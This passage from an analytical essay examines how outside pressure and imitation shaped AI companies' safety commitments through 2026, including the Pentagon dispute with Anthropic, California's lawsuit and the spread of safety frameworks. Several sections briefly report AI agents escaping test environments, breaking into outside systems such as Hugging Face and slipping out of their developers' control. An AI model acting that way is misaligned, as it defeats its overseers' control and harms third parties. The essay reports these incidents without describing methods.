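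- In late August Lin ruled for Anthropic in a 59-page decision. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of its views.
- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for it.

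Lin's ruling therefore did not free Anthropic from the designation, which remains in force for now. A few days after the ruling, a Pentagon official announced that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

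Anthropic's two limits haven't changed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) described the same two uses as off-limits in August. No law required Anthropic to keep these limits, and it had earlier relaxed other military restrictions, so the best explanation is that its leaders cared about these two and could afford to refuse. So's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (2026) reports that the company told the court the designation would probably hurt its revenue and its standing with investors, but its sales to other customers remained large. A company that cared just as much but depended on the Pentagon for half its sales might have given in.

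The limit on weapons may also be temporary. According to the newsletter *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*, Anthropic refused because it thought its AI was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. It could drop the limit without contradicting that reason once it thought Claude was reliable enough.

Anthropic's refusal did not necessarily stop the Pentagon from using AI in these ways, because the Pentagon could buy from another company. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same demands. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI did reach an agreement, which the newsletter describes as allowing autonomous weapons. Altman maintained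 that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the day Anthropic ended its firm promise to pause. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* contrasts this retreat with the public applause for Amodei's stand. The Pentagon probably didn't cause the retreat, since Karnofsky had been pressing for the revision for a year. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason.

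Anthropic kept two limits that a powerful customer openly attacked, but gave up a promise that no outsider is known to have asked it to drop. An ultimatum comes from a known party with a deadline, and a company that rejects it may win admirers. Competition is harder to defy in public because it changes what the company's own staff think is sensible.

### Former employees' silence at OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement mattered for OpenAI's other commitments too, because former employees are among the few people who know whether a company has kept its promises and no longer depend on it for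 a salary.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some with his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also removed the clause from its standard departure papers.

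OpenAI gave way quickly because it lost almost nothing by making the change, and nobody at the company could easily defend the clause in public. Vox had documents, so OpenAI couldn't dispute the facts for long. The company also had to recruit researchers who would now read their contracts carefully.

The change seems to have lasted. OpenAI can't cancel a release from a contract on its own the way it could cancel a policy, so the people it released remain free to speak. Staff who have left since depend on the company's current terms, and outsiders have less evidence about those. But Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson both criticised OpenAI openly when they left in 2026, which suggests the old clause has not returned.

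### British legislators and Google's late paperwork

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller account in late April. The year before, Google had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks.

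In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British members of parliament and peers accused Google of breaking that pledge. They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, even if the company labels it experimental. They also asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable and the names of the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model.

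Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. It did not accept that it had been late. The Seoul text set no deadline and did not define "deployment", so Google could dispute the charge without disputing any of the dates.

That November Google published a model card and a safety framework report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro. The legislators had asked for this kind of prompt publication, but their letter may have had little influence. The European Union's documentation rules for general-purpose models had applied since August, and California had just passed SB 53, which also requires documentation. The legislators could only embarrass Google, unless they could persuade the British government to legislate.

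### The employees' letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The published text reports 1,171 signatures, and more people signed later. The employees warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

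The letter did not ask any employer to do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like companies to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

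The letter was also an odd case of employees pressing their bosses, since many of the bosses had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Chief executives who want rules for the whole industry can use such a letter to show politicians that their staff agree. The letter probably also made it safer for junior employees to say they were worried.

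The companies responded mostly with statements. On 12 September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. On one day in early December, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all still asking for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

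The letter's request for international tools to slow development remains unmet. The companies' change of tone has lasted about three months. It is hard to tell how much of it came from the letter, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation also encouraged it. The letter also contained no threat. Nobody who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said they would stop work if Washington did nothing, whereas Google's employees in 2018 objected to a particular contract and some of them resigned over it.

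### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more leverage over OpenAI. He began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough monitoring. The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act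 against conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. The Attorney General argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Bonta used OpenAI's voluntary promises against it, although he did not list SB 53 among the statutes on the complaint's first page. He alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees that broken safety promises can be deceptive business practices, a company could face penalties for them under a law that is not specific to AI.

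California is seeking repayment of improper gains, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct and remove the danger. The total penalty would depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each misled customer counted separately, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court order could matter more than the money because it might put a court in charge of checking OpenAI's monitoring.

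California's lawsuit against OpenAI is three weeks old and has not yet produced any change that could last. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company said it took misalignment seriously and had cooperated constructively, but Attorney General Bonta's complaint alleges that it answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards in August, before the investigation began, so the lawsuit did not cause that change.

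### What each group can withhold

| Source of pressure | What it can withhold | Demand | Response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Contracts, and contractors' use of Claude | Drop two limits on military use | Anthropic refused and sued | Limits kept; one designation upheld |
| Journalists and former staff | Reputation, and with it recruits | Let former OpenAI staff speak | Released them within a week | Seems to have lasted |
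| British legislators | Reputation | Prompt safety reports from Google | Denied any breach | Prompt at one later launch; cause unclear |
| AI company employees | Labour, though they did not threaten to | Government help with tools for slowing down | Executives agreed; brief voluntary pauses | No international tools yet |
| California's attorney general | Licence to operate as before | Proper safeguards during testing | OpenAI contests the suit | Undecided |

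The strength of the threat doesn't predict these results well. The Pentagon did Anthropic more harm than Vox did OpenAI, but only Vox got what it wanted. OpenAI had little reason to keep its clause once the public knew about it, while Anthropic's leaders had publicly committed to their two limits. Pressure seems to work best when the demand is precise and easy to meet, and when outsiders can see whether the company has met it.

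Governments have more leverage than the other groups because they can stop a company from selling its products. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with federal export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns, as Nolan reported. Neither company could ignore these demands the way Google could ignore a letter from legislators. But the federal government used this power with few published rules, and in the same year it punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction. A company can't rely on a government to defend its safety commitments if the next minister may oppose them.

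Reputational pressure is the easiest kind of outside pressure to apply and to ignore. Four of the nine companies graded in the AI Safety Index, a public report card, did not answer its questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Why pressure can produce empty programmes

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, tested whether outside pressure changes what companies do or only what they display. They surveyed the largest American industrial and service companies in the mid-1990s about their ethics programmes, and 254, about a quarter, responded.

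The researchers compared outside pressure and top executives' commitment as possible causes of these programmes. They judged outside pressure partly by press coverage of a company's ethical failures and by its managers' awareness of the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines, under which a convicted company could get a lower fine if it had a programme to prevent misconduct. Company officers who answered the survey rated the executives' commitment.

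They also divided the programmes' features by how easily everyday work could continue unaffected by them. A company can issue a code of ethics and leave its sales managers to behave exactly as before. If it also considers ethical conduct in their performance reviews, the managers have a reason to change.

Outside pressure was associated with the features that are easy to keep separate from everyday work, while executives' commitment was associated with both these features and the ones built into that work. This fits Westphal and Zajac's findings on unused incentive plans.

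This is probably because people respond to what outsiders can check. A judge deciding on a fine or a journalist writing about a scandal can ask to see the ethics code, but would struggle to find out how a manager conducts performance reviews. An executive who only wants to satisfy them can therefore stop at the code, while one who cares about misconduct will also want the reviews to address it, and has the authority to change them.

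The survey covers one period, so it can't show whether executives' commitment came before the programmes or grew out of them. An ethics officer might rate a company's executives as committed because it has a good programme. Companies that were proud of their programmes may also have been more likely to respond. An empty programme doesn't always stay that way, since staff hired to run it may start to take it seriously and ask for more.

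The AI cases fit the pattern only in part. Pressure can easily produce a document like Google's model card, but a card published promptly may still describe poor tests. OpenAI's release of its former staff was different because it took effect as soon as the company granted it and needed no further work. California is pressing for monitoring during research, which is part of OpenAI's internal daily work. A letter would probably get a better description of that monitoring, but a subpoena or a court-appointed inspector has a better chance of establishing whether it works.

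### Are investors a help or a hindrance?

Hermle and Leicht expected investors to push companies to abandon costly safety promises, and investors now have a lot at stake. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Guiso and colleagues found lower integrity scores at listed companies, which also fits Hermle and Leicht's expectation.

Some evidence points the other way. The Just Security article cites a study of 52 listed American companies by researchers from the TechForward Investors initiative. Companies with formal arrangements for handling risks to society had less volatile share prices, which should appeal to cautious investors. But such a study can't easily separate the effect of the arrangements from that of being a large, stable company that can afford them. The article's author, who sat on Meta's Oversight Board, was also arguing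 for more bodies like it.

Anthropic's listing is the most direct test so far of how outside pressure affects commitments. It made the company disclose more about its trust and its models. Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic had kept the two limits that lost it the Pentagon's business, so they evidently didn't think those limits ruined its prospects. Anthropic announced its voluntary delays in the same month as the listing.

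But Anthropic made these decisions when investors were eager to buy and sales were growing fast. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, so investors can pressure the company mainly by selling their shares or refusing to invest more. Anthropic may well need more of their money to pay for computing. A second long delay, announced after a bad quarter and shortly before Anthropic had to raise more money, would show much more about what its investors will tolerate.

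## How safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only AI company with a safety framework. By March 2025 twelve companies had one. If the other eleven were copying Anthropic, a careful company can raise standards across its industry by setting an example. If they were responding to governments, Anthropic's example may have mattered mainly because officials noticed it, and companies might lose interest in frameworks when officials do.

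### Three channels

Organisations in the same line of work tend to become alike. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) explained this by three channels. Organisations copy a successful leader when they are unsure what works (mimetic). They hire people who share ideas about how to do the job properly, because those people trained together, read the same research and move between employers (normative). Governments, or others an organisation depends on, press it to conform (coercive).

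Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their examples. WNET, a public television station in New York, faced deep cuts in government funding during the Reagan years and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. Two channels operated at once, since political pressure pushed the station to change and the consultants supplied the model.

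DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy one another most where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, conditions that describe AI safety well. But they also argued that "the state and the professions" had replaced market competition as the main force making organisations alike. Anthropic's hope of a race to the top relies on competition, the force they thought had weakened.

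Each channel should leave different evidence. If companies copied Anthropic, its closest rivals should have followed first, and their documents should share some peculiarities of Anthropic's framework. If professional norms spread the frameworks, companies should use the same technical terms and advisers. If governments pressed companies to adopt them, many documents should have appeared just before official deadlines.

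### Why two takeover defences spread differently

*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) is a well-known study of how practices spread between companies. It compares two defences that American companies used against hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder acquires too large a stake, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute is a large payment to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover.

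Poison pills spread quickly from board to board, and a company was more likely to adopt one if it shared directors with companies that already had. Golden parachutes spread slowly, and a company was more likely to adopt one if others in the same metropolitan area had done so. Davis and Greve attributed the difference partly to how acceptable directors found each defence. A director could present a pill to another board as a way of protecting shareholders, while a parachute looked more like a favour to the executives.

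Delaware's highest court upheld the poison pill in 1985. Adoption dates alone could not show whether companies then adopted it because they were copying one another or because their lawyers had all read the same ruling. Davis and Greve could separate the two explanations because they had data on hundreds of companies and knew which ones shared directors.

Shared directors no longer seem to spread policies between companies in this way. In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, Chu and Davis (2016) traced more than 27,000 directors on almost 2,500 American boards from 1997 to 2010. In 1974 more than 90 people had each served on at least five major boards, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. Directors with many seats matter because someone on two boards connects only one pair of companies, while someone on ten connects 45. When Chu and Davis revisited an earlier study of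 how corporate policies spread, they found that ties to previous adopters no longer explained the spread.

Practices that spread quickly among AI companies therefore probably do so in other ways, such as through staff who change employers or outside experts who advise several companies. An adviser to five AI companies connects ten pairs of them, just as a director on five boards would.

### The adoption timeline

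The UK and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at their summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", as quoted in Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They also agreed to accountable governance and public transparency. According to the UK government, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gives the deadline for the frameworks as 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris.

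| Date | Event | Frameworks so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | 3 |
| **21 May 2024** | **Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments** | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, a coding start-up: AGI Readiness Policy | 4 |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company: AI Safety Framework | 5 |
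| February 2025 | Meta: Frontier AI Framework | 6 |
| February 2025 | G42, an Emirati company: Frontier AI Safety Framework | 7 |
| February 2025 | Cohere, a Canadian developer: Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 8 |
| February 2025 | Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework | 9 |
| February 2025 | Amazon: Frontier Model Safety Framework | 10 |
| February 2025 | xAI: Risk Management Framework, at first only a draft | 11 |
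| **10 February 2025** | **Deadline set at Seoul** | |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia: Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 12 |

Four more companies, Magic, Nvidia, Minimax and 01.AI, joined the original sixteen. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update adding organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

At the end of 2025, METR listed frameworks from twelve of the 20 signatories, or 60%, and none from six. The other two had published something different, IBM a summary of its existing AI governance and Samsung a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. But four of the twelve companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had them before they appeared on the list of signatories. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework in May 2024, seven published one by the deadline.

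The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. METR's earlier count of twelve included every company with a framework, whenever it was published, so the matching figures don't show that adoption had stopped. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so a higher count after that date would be weaker evidence of voluntary adoption.

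Publishing a framework was also a weak test of whether a company had kept its pledge. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet some part of it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented and OpenAI's as in progress, based partly on the companies' own survey answers. It could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

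### What the dates suggest

Six companies published frameworks within days of the deadline, which imitation alone can hardly explain. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had been able to read Anthropic's policy for 17 months, and Anthropic did nothing in February 2025 that would have made it more attractive to copy. The rush also ended abruptly. Between March and December, none of the eight remaining signatories published a framework that METR counted.

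All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. The pledge may have caused them to publish their frameworks, but companies that already planned to write one would also have been the most willing to sign.

The governments had no way to punish a company that missed the deadline, and this weakened the pledge. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had no framework when France hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. Inflection AI also missed the deadline, but its failure is probably weaker evidence of this. Most of its staff had gone to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it may have had little frontier work left to govern.

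The first three frameworks came before the Seoul summit and look like better evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic. They were Anthropic's closest rivals, so we would expect them to imitate it first. But governments were already involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all joined the White House commitments in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. That autumn, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI responded in October with an update announcing its Preparedness team and a planned risk policy, which became the Preparedness Framework.

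Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, perhaps to arrive with the promised document already written. It must have been working on the framework for some time, and nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic's policy or the approaching summit did more to get it finished.

Dates can show when a company decided to publish, but not where it got the contents. A company might wait for an official deadline and then copy most of its framework from a rival.

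### Borrowed wording and METR's part

The clearest sign of copying is in Microsoft's framework, which grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework did. The definitions also match closely. OpenAI, as quoted by METR, describes a critical model as one that helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft rates a model critical if it meaningfully helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat".

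The similarities between Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks are evidence that Microsoft copied OpenAI. Two companies thinking separately about biological weapons might both distinguish novices from experts, but they would be much less likely to choose the same four grades and nearly the same phrase. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and sold its models, so it had ample opportunity to study OpenAI's approach. Anthropic can claim only indirect credit for what Microsoft adopted.

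Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" similarly resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". This is weaker evidence, because "critical" and "capability" are ordinary words in this field and most frameworks used thresholds by then.

Much of what the frameworks share could also have come from METR. METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and that the first company piloted one that September. METR, then named ARC Evals, had already tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. So when OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic, it may have been copying its rival, or both companies may have gotten the idea from METR.

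Magic's policy shows some influence from professionals, and it is perhaps the best example of this second route among the twelve cases. One of the four dangers it lists is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", meaning that an AI could copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep itself running. ARC Evals had already used that name in its own research. Magic was also a small company under much less political pressure than Google or Microsoft, and it published its policy months before its name appeared on the official Seoul list.

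METR also made frameworks easier to write. In August 2024, three months after Seoul, it published a comparison of the existing frameworks, which it updated in November. Signatories that had never written a framework could now use a list of the usual parts, with examples of each. METR has since published sample drafts, which it says are illustrations and not recommendations, and it offers to talk to companies considering a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, produced its own list of components.

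Comparing Forum members with the other signatories is a crude version of Davis and Greve's test. All six companies that belonged to the Forum at the deadline had published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. This fits the idea that practices spread among people who meet regularly. But the members were also the richest developers, with the most staff to write such documents and the most to lose from a public failure. Twenty companies are too few to separate these explanations as Davis and Greve did.

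The frameworks that differ most from the others came from companies with weaker links to this group. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia focus on the risks of particular uses instead of only on catastrophes. Cohere, for example, covers malware and discrimination. Both companies seem to have met the governments' request for a framework without fully adopting the specialists' view of what it should contain.

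### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic believes that its example mattered. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said it had originally hoped that announcing the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, giving companies a reason "to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards. It also hoped that these policies would over time become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws.

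A company might follow another's lead out of self-interest. Business customers and researchers weighing job offers may ask why it has no safety framework when its rival does. The rival's example also shows that such a policy is workable. Before September 2023, an executive could argue that no serious AI company would publish conditions for pausing its own work. After that, a colleague could point to one that had done so and was still raising money.

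Anthropic also hoped its capability thresholds would persuade people outside the company. If it found that one of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, it would add safeguards to that model and use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic judged that some of this had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and some companies had built classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic was less satisfied with the thresholds. Its tests had given ambiguous results, which were a weak argument for others to act. It also thought governments had moved slowly.

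The classifiers would be the more impressive success, since they require engineering work and a framework can remain on paper. But it is also hard to show that other companies copied them from Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, so each company might have added protections because its own test results were worrying, even if Anthropic had never announced any.

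#### The promise to match a better safeguard

Anthropic also promised in its 2026 policy to try to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and costs about the same. For example, if OpenAI developed a classifier that stopped far more jailbreaks than Anthropic's for a similar running cost, Anthropic would have to try to do as well, but it could keep releasing models in the meantime.

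A promise to match rivals' safeguards turns part of the race to the top into a stated rule. Under the original idea, a company improves its safeguards and hopes that embarrassment or competition will lead the others to do the same. A company that has promised to match its rivals has a reason to act even if no customer or journalist notices that it has fallen behind. If every developer made this promise, any one company's best affordable safeguard would gradually become the standard for all of them.

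At present the promise mostly helps improvements reach Anthropic. It does not help them spread from Anthropic to a rival that has made no such promise. Anthropic also has to learn about the better safeguard, which its inventor may keep secret for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic itself then judges whether the safeguard is much better at a similar cost. The promise does not cover a safeguard that works well because its owner spends ten times as much on it.

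The mechanism behind the race to the top can also spread weaker terms. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, and OpenAI added one to its own framework six months later. OpenAI's clause has its own conditions, so it was not simply a copy, but once one leading company has reserved the right to relax its safeguards, a second can do so with less embarrassment.

### How company practice entered law

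On the rival reading, governments were the main reason the frameworks spread. They got sixteen companies to promise what three were already doing, set a deadline, and later began to write the practice into law. Competition had produced three frameworks in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and two of those came after governments had started asking about safety policies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already produced safety frameworks when governments asked the rest of the industry for them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Without the three companies' examples, officials might have asked for something vaguer, or other companies might have replied that nobody knew how to write such a document.

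The same structure then appeared in legislation. METR sets passages from the European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 beside the companies' texts. Under the Code, developers define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They also have to estimate when they might pass the highest level, so that officials can prepare (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Legislators in California asked large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and allowed for several tiers. New York's law followed in December 2025.

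Zhang and colleagues describe governments in different parts of the world as reaching similar conclusions independently, which seems doubtful for Europe and the United States. Legislators might well have decided on their own that AI companies should test their models. They would be less likely to think independently of requiring a published company document that ties each tier of capability to safeguards prepared in advance, less than three years after METR and Anthropic publicized the idea. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the voluntary standards "helped to inform" these laws, and the shared structure supports that claim.

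So an evaluator influenced a few companies, those companies influenced governments, and governments influenced many more companies. Safety frameworks became a general practice largely because governments took them up. Competition among companies had done much less by itself. Anthropic's supporters can still fairly say that the later steps needed an example to work from.

Laws may do more to keep frameworks in place than to spread them. A company that published a framework under the voluntary Seoul pledge could later have removed it and faced only bad publicity. That company must now have one if California's law covers it.

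### Chinese companies

Zhipu AI was among the original Seoul signatories, and 01.AI and Minimax joined later. None of the three had a framework on METR's list at the end of 2025. Chinese developers had meanwhile made a separate set of promises at home.

Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to look harder at how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. These commitments resemble the White House's 2023 list more than a safety framework, because they don't tie particular safeguards to particular levels of model ability.

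The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework came from outside the large companies. That same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model needs stronger protection and more oversight. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its release or further development.

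The government is an obvious influence on the companies' commitments, since a state-backed body organised the commitments and Chinese regulators already required safety assessments for public AI services. The Shanghai framework also shows the influence of research shared across the profession. For biological risks, it recommends LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work that Anthropic had used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers in Shanghai could have adopted the test from published work without any contact between the companies.

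DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and the ability to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results. A count of published frameworks would miss such tests.

### Assessors inside the companies

A newer practice seems to have spread between companies in about a month. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

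In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors, all organisations that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI had probably begun talks with the four organisations before Anthropic's announcement, because it had to agree on access, confidentiality and publication with each of them, which would have been hard to do in a month. This makes it less likely that OpenAI copied Anthropic, even though it announced second, or that it chose four organisations to avoid looking less open than its rival. Anthropic may still have influenced when OpenAI announced the agreements, or how much access it was willing to give.

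Both companies also had the same reasons to act, so they may have chosen the same remedy without either copying the other. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed by September that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. Both chief executives had called for slower development that month, and outsiders could reasonably ask to check what was happening inside the companies.

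METR is the most concrete link between the two arrangements. It took part in both, so its staff could bring what they learned in one negotiation to the other, much as a director who had seen one board adopt a poison pill could explain it to another. Having an established evaluator available would also help explain why this practice spread faster than safety frameworks did. In 2023 each company had to write a long document about dangers that nobody knew how to measure, while in 2026 it could sign an agreement with an evaluator that already had staff, methods and experience working with AI companies.

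Records of when OpenAI first discussed embedded assessors, and whose terms it started from, would be better evidence of whether it imitated Anthropic than the dates of the two announcements. If OpenAI's drafts began with the terms METR had agreed with Anthropic, that would be good evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic and that the terms reached it through METR. If OpenAI's talks with all four organisations were already well advanced in September, Anthropic was only the first to announce.

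## Whether a standard keeps its content as it spreads

Twelve AI companies had safety frameworks by March 2025, but a company can publish one without the parts that might stop it from releasing a model. If later adopters did this, they copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a framework more than its standard of conduct. Weaker terms can also spread, when one company relaxes a rule and its rivals follow.

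### Which parts other companies took up

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include some form of accountability, a provision for updates, and safeguards for released models. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of model tests, and conditions for halting deployment each appear in nine, while conditions for halting development appear in eight. Seven address elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do.

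Companies do seem to have left out some of the provisions that would restrict them most. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no condition for halting development in their frameworks, although they had all promised at Seoul not to develop a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Such a condition could force a company to give up a product, whereas an accountability section can describe committees that already exist, and an update provision lets the company change its mind.

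Cost only partly explains which elements companies leave out, because protecting model weights is expensive and nearly every framework covers it. Companies want to keep their weights from competitors anyway, and a general promise of good security commits them to little. Elicitation is the element most often missing, and it takes specialist knowledge as well as money. The five companies that left it out were Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, none of which belonged to the developers' industry association when the frameworks were due.

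### What a count leaves out

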